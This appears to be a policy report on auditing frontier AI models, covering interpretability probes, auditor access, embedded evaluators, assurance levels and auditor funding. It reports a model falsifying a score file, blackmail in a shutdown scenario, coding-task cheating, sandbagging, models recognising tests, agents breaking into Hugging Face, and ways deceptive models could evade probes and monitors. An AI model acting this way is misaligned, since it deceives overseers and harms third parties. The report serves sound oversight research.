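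In another case, from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that recorded the score. The lens showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures. Anyone reading the transcript could already see the edit, so the lens only added evidence about intent.

Internal evidence was more useful for assessing evaluation awareness, which had made red-team results hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, which by the formula for clean runs puts the rate in this scenario below 1.7%, with 95% confidence. But the lens gave "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and the model's written reasoning described the scenario as a test in 71% of runs.

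The researchers then removed the activation patterns for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words. With these removed, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most runs it still refused, often saying that blackmail is wrong. No customer will use the altered model, so the 7% rate doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in real use. For a regulator, the important finding is that the clean result depended partly on the model recognising the test.

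They also used the lens to compare tests with real use. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered a score for evaluation awareness on all 11 sets of tests they tried, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. An auditor could use such a score to choose the more convincing of two versions of a test. The score would be less useful for deciding whether a model had recognised a particular test, because six of 16 evaluations scored no higher than ordinary conversations with Claude.

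What an audit finds also depends on which kinds of request the auditor tests. The researchers examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On routine coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud", even when nothing in the requested code explained them. It showed no such words on other kinds of request, so an auditor who tried only general conversation would have seen no sign of the problem.

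These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and its researchers chose which cases to describe. The company has released code so that others can try the method on models with public weights, but outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiments unless Anthropic gives them access to Claude's activations.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive. If an auditor runs it on a million replies, it would flag about 95 deceptive replies and about 10,000 honest ones.

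| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) flag deceptive replies. At five minutes per alarm, the auditor would need about 840 hours to check them all by hand.

Counting the alarms instead of checking them doesn't solve the problem. A completely honest model would produce about 10,000 alarms in a million replies. Chance would often move that number up or down by 100, so a total of 10,094 would look normal.

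The auditor can do better by using the probe where she already has grounds for suspicion. If red-teamers have found a type of task on which 1 reply in 100 is deceptive, about 49% of the replies the probe flags on that task will be deceptive. She could also apply a second check to the flagged replies. If that check is as accurate as the probe and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, about 47% of the replies flagged by both will be deceptive, even at the original rate of 1 in 10,000. But two probes trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check should be of a different kind.

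In Anthropic's transcripts of Opus 4.6, a method that describes activations in sentences flagged only 198 of about 94,000 points as showing evaluation awareness that the model's output did not mention. A simple score from a different method, the Jacobian lens, ranked a flagged point above an unflagged one about 85% of the time. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the 198 flagged points would also catch about 6,500 of the others. The first method may also have flagged some of the 198 by mistake.

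### Could a deceptive model escape inspection?

Sceptics doubt sparse autoencoders in particular, and also doubt that any way of reading activations will reliably find deception.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that autoencoders gave an auditing agent little benefit on any type of model, though they helped on some individual models. On one that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, an autoencoder raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 runs to 8. But an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised them to 14, and one of the prompting tools raised them to 15. An auditor with a limited budget would have little reason to start with an autoencoder, although a better one could change that.

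The Jacobian lens reads only patterns that make up less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, according to Anthropic, and the model can do familiar things without them. When researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens might miss a well-practised form of misconduct for the same reason. They don't claim that monitoring these patterns is enough to show that a model is safe.

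Detectors can also fail on cases unlike those they were trained on. Goyal and colleagues found that deeper access does not always help a probe detect new kinds of lie. If developers train a model until a detector stops flagging it, the model may learn to hide the evidence instead of behaving better. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training can defeat methods that read activations. Auditors should therefore keep some of their methods out of developers' training.

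Defenders of interpretability can reply that behavioural tests have the same weaknesses. The auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, but its probe scores were high. A model could escape both kinds of examination only by controlling its activations as well as its answers. Interpretability methods are also improving. The Jacobian lens detected both "reward" and "bias" in the model from Marks and colleagues, whereas the logit lens, an older technique, detected neither.

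Interpretability can't guarantee the detection of deception, as sceptics say, and no such guarantee is claimed for the Jacobian lens. This is a reason not to rely on interpretability alone. Cedar shows why an auditor would still want it, provided she can check whether her probe works on the model she is auditing.

### Pass marks, corroboration and leads

A pass mark requires known error rates. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a method misses fewer than 5% of sandbagging models. By the formula for clean runs, the method would have to detect 59 such models in a row. It would need a similar record on models that don't sandbag to show that it rarely flags them by mistake. AISI's final game had two sandbagging models and three that were not. The 56 models in *AuditBench* all have planted behaviours, and no set of tools found all of them. Even a perfect record on planted behaviour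 might not carry over to deception that arose by accident in a much larger model.

Internal evidence can already corroborate other findings. Suppose a probe suggests that the model in the break-in example is failing on purpose, and the model breaks into the network once the auditor removes the suspicious activation pattern. This would show that the model already had the skill, because such a small change is very unlikely to have taught it to hack. The regulator could then act on what the model did, without having to trust the auditor's interpretation of its activations.

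If removing the pattern has no effect, the high probe scores are still a reason to run further tests. A regulator could reasonably require the developer to cooperate with those tests and delay a decision while they continue. It should not fail the model on the probe scores alone, since double negatives caused the rise in Baobab's scores.

The regulator could conclude less from low scores. The model may lack the skill, or the probe may have learned the wrong pattern, as Oak's did. An auditor who finds nothing should therefore report which methods she used and whether they detected behaviour she had planted. Without that check, her audit adds almost no evidence if red-teaming also found nothing.

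## How much access do auditors need, and can it be given safely?

The access an auditor needs depends on the question she has to answer. Ordinary queries are enough to measure whether a model treats two groups of people differently. An auditor searching for a lie or a hidden skill does better if she can also read the model's activations or retrain it. To check whether a company follows its own safety rules, she needs access to its records and staff. Developers can provide most of this access while keeping the weights on their own computers. In 2026, however, they still largely chose which questions outside auditors could investigate and which models and employees they had access to.

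### What each kind of access makes possible

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al.) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. One reason is that there are too many possible inputs to test. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret ten-letter password. There are about 141 trillion possible passwords, so an auditor making a million queries a day would need more than 380,000 years to try them all. If she has access to the model's weights, she can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. Gradients may not lead her to the password, but they give her a better way to search than guessing.

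In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to work, since a developer may provide enough of one but not another. Brundage and colleagues would add governance records, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff.

| Access | Question it helps to answer |
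|---|---|
| Queries to the released product | What can an ordinary user make it do? |
| Versions without filters or refusal training | Does the model fail because it can't do the task or because a safeguard stops it? |
| Earlier versions saved during training | When did a behaviour appear? |
| Word probabilities | How close is the model to giving a dangerous answer? |
| Activations | Does the model hold information that its answer leaves out? |
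| Weights, or a service that retrains the model | Does brief retraining bring out a hidden skill? |
| Training data | Where might a behaviour have come from? |
| Internal test results and incident records | Did the developer report everything it found? |
| Governance records and staff interviews | Does the company follow its own rules? |

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would start with the last row. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. That is an exaggeration, but an employee can quickly show an auditor which of a thousand files describes the final training run. The auditor still has to check the file, because the employee may be mistaken or protecting the company.

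Charnock and colleagues combine the items into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without filters or refusal training; the model's written reasoning | Topics in the training data, the product's standing instructions, the developer's statements about its own tests | A minor update or a low-risk model |
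| AL2 | Also word probabilities and retraining on the auditor's examples | Also detailed test methods and settings | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Also full activations and gradients, and retraining towards any goal the auditor sets | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | A release decision that depends on the results |

They believe these levels correspond to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. In January 2026 they judged AL2 to be clearly feasible for developers. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a model with secret weights.

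Later that year, outside testers still worked mainly through queries. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning, all through a programming interface. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers provided their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. The model access in both cases resembles AL1, although the second had the advantage of covering models unavailable to the public.

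A rule that named only these levels would be as ambiguous as one that granted "grey-box access". Charnock and colleagues count reading some activations as grey-box access, but do not list activations under AL2. An auditor with a legal right to "AL2" might therefore have no right to use a probe, which reads activations.

### Can more data make up for less access?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as a minimum, partly because it carries fewer risks than deeper access, but leaves open when an auditor needs more. Sarah Cen, who co-wrote it, later helped to study that question. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits and varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the probe the auditor could train, which represented computing power. They ran each combination 64 times. If two combinations work equally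 well, a developer that refuses to share activations might offer more queries instead.

The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 50% of another, the gap is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and measured the error in the auditor's estimates. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from deeper access makes sense because the model's outputs already contain the information needed to calculate the gap.

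They scored the other two audits by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. If three lies score 9, 6 and 4, and three honest replies score 7, 3 and 2, the lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.50, and a perfect detector gets 1.

In the second audit, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender asked how its model treats one applicant might send back the decision on a similar applicant whom the model treats better. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.50, however many queries she made. Seeing the raw score behind each decision added 0.08 on average. Access to hidden layers, the layers of activations between input and output, helped further. The layer nearest the output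 added 0.06. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

The third audit looked for lies by four language models with public weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The models classified statements as true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model instructed to deceive misclassified a statement that it otherwise classified correctly. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

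| What the auditor had | Kind of lie | AUROC | Lies caught if she wrongly flags 1% of honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | Same as in training | 0.90 | 30% |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | Same as in training | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | Same as in training | 0.98 | 72% |
| 3,000 transcripts, six hidden layers | Same as in training | 0.99 | 83% |
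| 3,000 transcripts, six hidden layers | New | 0.67 | 4% |

The last column is illustrative and assumes that the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, an auditor who could catch five in six lies of the kind she had trained on would catch about one in 23 lies of a new kind.

On average, 30 times as many transcripts did not fully make up for one missing layer. For Mistral's model, however, enough transcripts could replace the hidden layers. The reply text alone was also more informative for some models than for others, with an AUROC of 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma. A regulator that tested only Gemma might conclude that auditors hardly need activations.

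The new lies included pretending not to know an answer when a user had stated a harmful purpose, and claiming the opposite of an earlier self-description. In a third kind, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. On the new lies, probes for Llama and Mistral's model scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Training the probes on more transcripts of the original lies often made them slightly worse at detecting new ones. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor with access to one hidden layer would probably gain more from varied examples of lying than from access to the other layers.

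The lie-detection results come from small probes, with at most 30,000 parameters for each layer of access, and a better method might do more with the same access. The classifiers in the first two audits had fewer than 1,000 parameters each, so they are a poor guide to frontier models. The lie detectors also represented text by something close to a count of each word in it. A human auditor can understand a reply and ask a follow-up question, so the study may underrate what auditors could do with text alone. It may also underrate white-box access, because the simulated auditors only read activations and did not alter them or retrain the model. Retraining was the method that exposed a deliberately underperforming model in AISI's auditing game.

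### Time and computing power

The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, testers can usually run the tests they already have, but they lack time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A longer audit may delay a release. It also gives the developer more time to change the model, so the version tested may differ from the one the developer sells.

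Deeper access can save some of this time. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the answer is a short phrase that she knows in advance, and she can see the model's word probabilities, she can calculate the answer's probability with a single query. Extra documents take more time, and an auditor with a week can't read them all. She also couldn't find the ten-letter password by guessing in any realistic amount of time.

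Auditors also need enough computing power. With a small token budget, testers could have missed GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to break into AISI's hardest simulated network. A rule on access should therefore specify a computing budget and a processing speed as well as a number of days.

### Six days at OpenAI

Goyal and colleagues present the investigation of the Hugging Face breach as an example of limited authority. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, study the agents' behaviour. The researchers were limited to six days and seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information.

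METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms these terms but makes some of them look more reasonable. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and then invited the investigators back twice. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

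The extra visits improved the findings. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. Until that visit, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a joint project, when it was actually an agent's name.

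Other restrictions were more serious. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The agreed questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model would want to know all three. The investigators could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't query the main model, so they could read what it had done but not test how it would act if the situation changed.

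They used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, reading all 1,300 once would take nearly three hours under the old limit and 16 minutes under the new one.

No person could read that much in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. It made errors that they did not notice for some time. Some of the agents in the attack were also running on Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They had to trust an AI model instead of the developer, and it is doubtful that this was better.

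### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company for a longer period, could avoid some of these problems. Krywko reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The same month, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

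On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the assessment, these include model versions saved during training, source code, data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describe the limits.

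| Organisation | What it will examine | Reported terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions; staff selected by OpenAI |
| METR | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and whether its monitoring recognises such behaviour | Freedom to choose its tests in the first assessment; scope of the second still under discussion in November |
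| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Models, safety documents and researchers approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | "Deep access", without public details |

Apollo's task shows why one kind of access is rarely enough. It will assess four claims, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The first is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, which Apollo can check only with training data and records. The second is that strong tests do not bring out subversion, and Apollo needs access to the models to check this. The third is that models have not attempted subversion inside OpenAI, so Apollo needs records of internal use. The fourth is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, so Apollo must also examine the monitoring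 systems.

This is much more access than a week of queries, but less than an employee has. Apollo may speak only to staff whom OpenAI selects, and must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through the company. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though Apollo says the company agreed not to do so merely because a fact is unfavourable. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

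Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners, but argues that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, doubts that the assessments are independent at all. Both are right that the pledge of access remains unfulfilled. The most damaging restriction is probably that the assessments cover only agreed models and periods. If a model began to misbehave a month after the agreed period, even an excellent team with all the relevant code would miss it.

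Employee-like access can also affect the test itself. Transluce found in August that models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An embedded evaluator should therefore be able to appear to the model as an ordinary customer, or she may see only how it behaves with staff.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

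Developers worry that auditors will expose trade secrets, personal data or model weights. Some of this risk exists even with black-box access. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary queries to extract training data from a model or train an imitation of it. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design, and its activations and gradients may help an attacker reconstruct some of its weights. A version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Companies also fear that evaluators will take what they learn to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

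An auditor can study a model's internals without receiving a copy of it. She could send her prompts and her probe to the developer's server. The server would run the model, apply the probe to the activations and return only the scores. The lie-detection study suggests that she could work with little data, since its probes received 256 numbers per layer for each reply. The same interface could let her alter activations or retrain a temporary copy. The developer would keep the weights and could limit the number of queries.

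Such a service lets the developer watch what the auditor does, so the developer could learn which probes to train its next model against. Logs should still be kept because they help catch thieves, but an independent party could hold the detailed ones and open them only after a suspected leak. In the EU, the Commission can already order a provider to turn off logging of evaluators.

On-site work is often simpler for code, internal records and interviews. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in an exercise separate from the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the premises. Despite these strict physical controls, the researchers found several vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents.

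Secure remote computing could eventually reduce the need for such visits. In a secure enclave, isolated hardware runs the auditor's test on the developer's model without revealing either side's secrets to the other. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove mathematically that it had run a stated calculation, without revealing the model's weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, these tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models, and enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

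Personal data needs different treatment, because a customer's conversation is private even if it contains no trade secret. A developer could remove names before an auditor reads a conversation, or run the auditor's search itself and return only the number of matches. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. Such summaries can contain errors, as the Hugging Face analysis did, so the auditor would need to compare a sample of them with the originals, perhaps in a supervised room.

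Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that ordinary precautions can control most of the risk. These precautions include temporary accounts, background checks, confidentiality agreements and limiting each person's access to what their task requires. This view is based mainly on experience in other industries, and there is little public evidence on leaks from AI audits. Stolen weights would be harder to deal with than a leaked document, since a thief could run and copy the model indefinitely. A developer can therefore reasonably refuse to hand over the weights, but the risk of theft does not justify refusing interviews or probe scores.

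An auditor who works through the developer's server must still trust that the server runs the right model. A dishonest developer could substitute a safer one, much as the developer in the second simulated audit substituted answers. To prevent this, an inspector could visit the site and record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters them. The inspector could then check that the tested and released models have the same fingerprint.

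## Who should audit, by what standard, and who pays?

No kind of auditor yet has all the expertise, independence and staff that mandatory audits of frontier models would require. Government institutes take no fees from developers but usually need their permission to test. Non-profit groups do some of the most thorough evaluations, but with only a few dozen people. Commercial firms can hire faster, but the company they audit normally pays them. Published standards mostly cover how a company manages its work and give little guidance on red-teaming a model or interpreting its activations. A mandatory scheme would therefore need rules for auditors as well as developers, and it should stop developers from choosing their auditors or controlling what the auditors publish.

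### Who could do the work

| Auditor | Expertise | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Strong on security; may have secret information about threats | No fees from developers, but exposed to political pressure | Depends on public budgets |
| Non-profit evaluator | Strong on dangerous skills and misconduct by models | Donors can replace fees, but developers still control access | Small teams |
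| Commercial auditor | Large firms know audit procedure; specialist firms know models | The client usually pays | Can grow quickly if demand does |
| Embedded evaluator | Learns the company's systems in detail | Works beside the people she examines | Usually tied to one company at a time |

"Embedded" describes where an evaluator works, so it overlaps with the other three. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is a commercial firm that will work inside Anthropic, and METR, a non-profit, will do similar work at OpenAI.

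METR shows how far a non-profit can separate itself from the companies it studies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that METR has not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. She once described it as open to donations from those companies' individual employees, within limits, but METR's *Why donate?* now rules these out. METR still uses free model access and tokens from developers and competes with them for staff.

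Funding has recently become easier to find. METR's own list of announcements, *Updates*, reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to the tax filing cited by CNBC (2026). The two figures are not quite comparable, because donors can spread a commitment over several years. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from one funding initiative, more than METR's recorded contributions for that year.

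Trained people are harder to find. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Between January and early November 2026, it published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two summaries of tests before a model's release, and two accounts of three-week attempts to defeat a company's monitoring systems, alongside other research. An audit like Apollo Research's at OpenAI takes six people four months. At that rate, 48 auditors who did nothing else could complete 24 audits a year, which might cover every leading developer but not every new model.

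Commercial firms could add capacity. Vals AI, a start-up that measures how models perform on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million of new funding. But building benchmarks is different from breaking a model's safeguards or interpreting its activations, so a regulator could not count all 30 as frontier auditors. Adding up government and non-profit staff could also overstate capacity, because they sometimes work on the same projects. METR, for example, is a partner of AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

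Few organisations have every skill an audit needs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists, for example in biology or computer security, and take responsibility for the whole audit. A government institute could test the model for weapons-related skills while a non-profit tests it for deception and an accounting firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures. Dividing the work seems more realistic than waiting for one organisation that can do everything.

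### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels do not measure safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor examines | What may escape her | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
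| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through queries to several versions, and selected documents | Skills that need expert elicitation; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems in more depth; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
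| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their internals; any process, decision or relevant employee | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also the hardware, with surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

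For the developer whose model failed every break-in test, an AAL-1 auditor spends a few weeks trying to get the model to break in, and largely accepts the developer's account of how it trained the model. At AAL-2, she reruns some of the developer's own tests, asks staff how they decided to release the model, and checks that the version she tested is the one on sale. At AAL-3, she also tracks the developer's use of computing power, which should reveal whether it has secretly trained a more dangerous version. At AAL-4, she checks the computers and their records for tampering, in case the developer has falsified what she sees.

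The higher levels are meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. For example, she may examine a well-behaved public model while staff use a riskier one with wider permissions, or find that the public product resists every attack even though a thief could copy the weights from a poorly protected research server.

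In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and only some very recent assessments had reached it. Some other professions would not call work at this level an audit. Most outside assessments relied on public information and products. When developers gave assessors more access, it was usually under private contracts that let the developers influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

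They considered AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in length and variety of evidence, but falls short on independence because OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview.

AAL-3 requires tools and institutions that are not ready. Auditors would need reliable records of nearly all the company's computing, and software that detects when a model's behaviour drifts. They would also need an oversight body to inspect their work and somebody other than the developer to pay them. Secure enclaves are still far from ready, since Anthropic and AISI have jointly tested them only on small models that were not in commercial use. AAL-4 adds hardware checks, including taking apart sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible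 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 includes some red-teaming but no interpretability audit. AAL-2 lets auditors use a model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance, and comprehensive interpretability research starts at AAL-3. But a regulator can require a probe or a retraining test before AAL-3, because neither depends on surprise inspections or a complete record of computing power.

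The scale is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that auditors using it reach more accurate conclusions. People from METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write it, and all three organisations could gain work from mandatory audits. That is a reason to test the scale before writing it into law, although these organisations also know better than most what current audits miss.

### What the standards leave out

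The first harmonised standard under the EU AI Act is EN 18286:2026. A harmonised standard gives companies a recognised way to show compliance with part of an EU law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it sets requirements for a quality management system, the procedures by which an organisation controls its work. The European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers of high-risk AI systems who follow the standard are presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act.

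Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have testing procedures, but it is not one of the Act's duties on general-purpose models. A company can follow a procedure carefully and still run a weak test. A regulator could not learn from a certificate of good management whether a skilled red team could make the developer's model break into a network.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, such as assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. Together they allow an outside body to check how a company manages AI, and another body to check the certifier. Neither standard specifies how many attacks a frontier model should withstand or what an auditor should do with a suspicious probe score.

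NIST has published voluntary guidance that comes closer to red-teaming, including drafts on how developers should manage the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. In 2024, METR asked NIST to expand that guidance on elicitation and robust safeguards. ISO and IEC have also been developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI with a planned part on red-teaming. Such documents can establish common steps and vocabulary, but a regulator would still have to decide how much effort a test requires and which results are unacceptable.

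Standards for interpretability audits are further behind. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes ways to make AI systems explainable to the people who use or oversee them, but no established standard covers audits that look for skills a model conceals. Because the error rates of such audits are unknown, a standard could not yet set a pass mark, but it could require auditors to register their methods in advance and test them on behaviour deliberately planted in a model.

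Brundage and colleagues describe the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, their payment must not depend on the result, and they should choose their own methods. The standards do not specify who should pay them.

### When the audited company pays

Paying an auditor the same fee whatever she finds removes only the most direct conflict of interest. Suppose she earns $1 million for an audit and hopes to do four more for the same developer at the same fee. A harsh report wouldn't reduce her current fee, but it could lose her $4 million in future work.

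Rules in other industries often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that such a limit is hard to copy for frontier AI because there are few developers. An auditor with no other business would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and ten to stay within 10%. A large accounting firm could easily meet the limit because of its other clients, but a specialist might have to take on less relevant work.

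Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, sees the same danger in AI audits.

The second comes from company accounts. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. In 2023, auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits that PCAOB inspectors reviewed, according to Mondaq's *Take-Aways From Accountants' Liability 2025 Conference*. The figure was 39% in 2024. These figures show that even an old profession with detailed standards needs somebody to check its work. They don't measure how many company accounts were wrong, because inspectors tend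 to choose riskier audits and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion.

Frontier auditors also have reason to please developers because they need access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, says evaluators tell her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Auditors who take no fee feel this pressure too. OpenAI did not pay METR for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, though they stood by their findings. Paying auditors from another source will not make them fully independent if the developer can refuse them access next time.

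### Pooled fees and a body that audits auditors

Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pool the money for evaluators. Each developer could pay a levy, perhaps based on its revenue, into a fund that an independent body could use to appoint and pay auditors. An auditor's next contract would then depend on that body instead of the developer. The arrangement works only if developers neither control the fund nor choose from its list of auditors. Anthropic supports pooled or government funding in the long term, but is paying Accenture directly for now because it considers the work urgent.

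Accreditation would let a regulator exclude unqualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend several tiers of certificate, with separate endorsements for specialist subjects. An accrediting body should also check auditors' security, since holding developers' secrets makes them likely to attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to run public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

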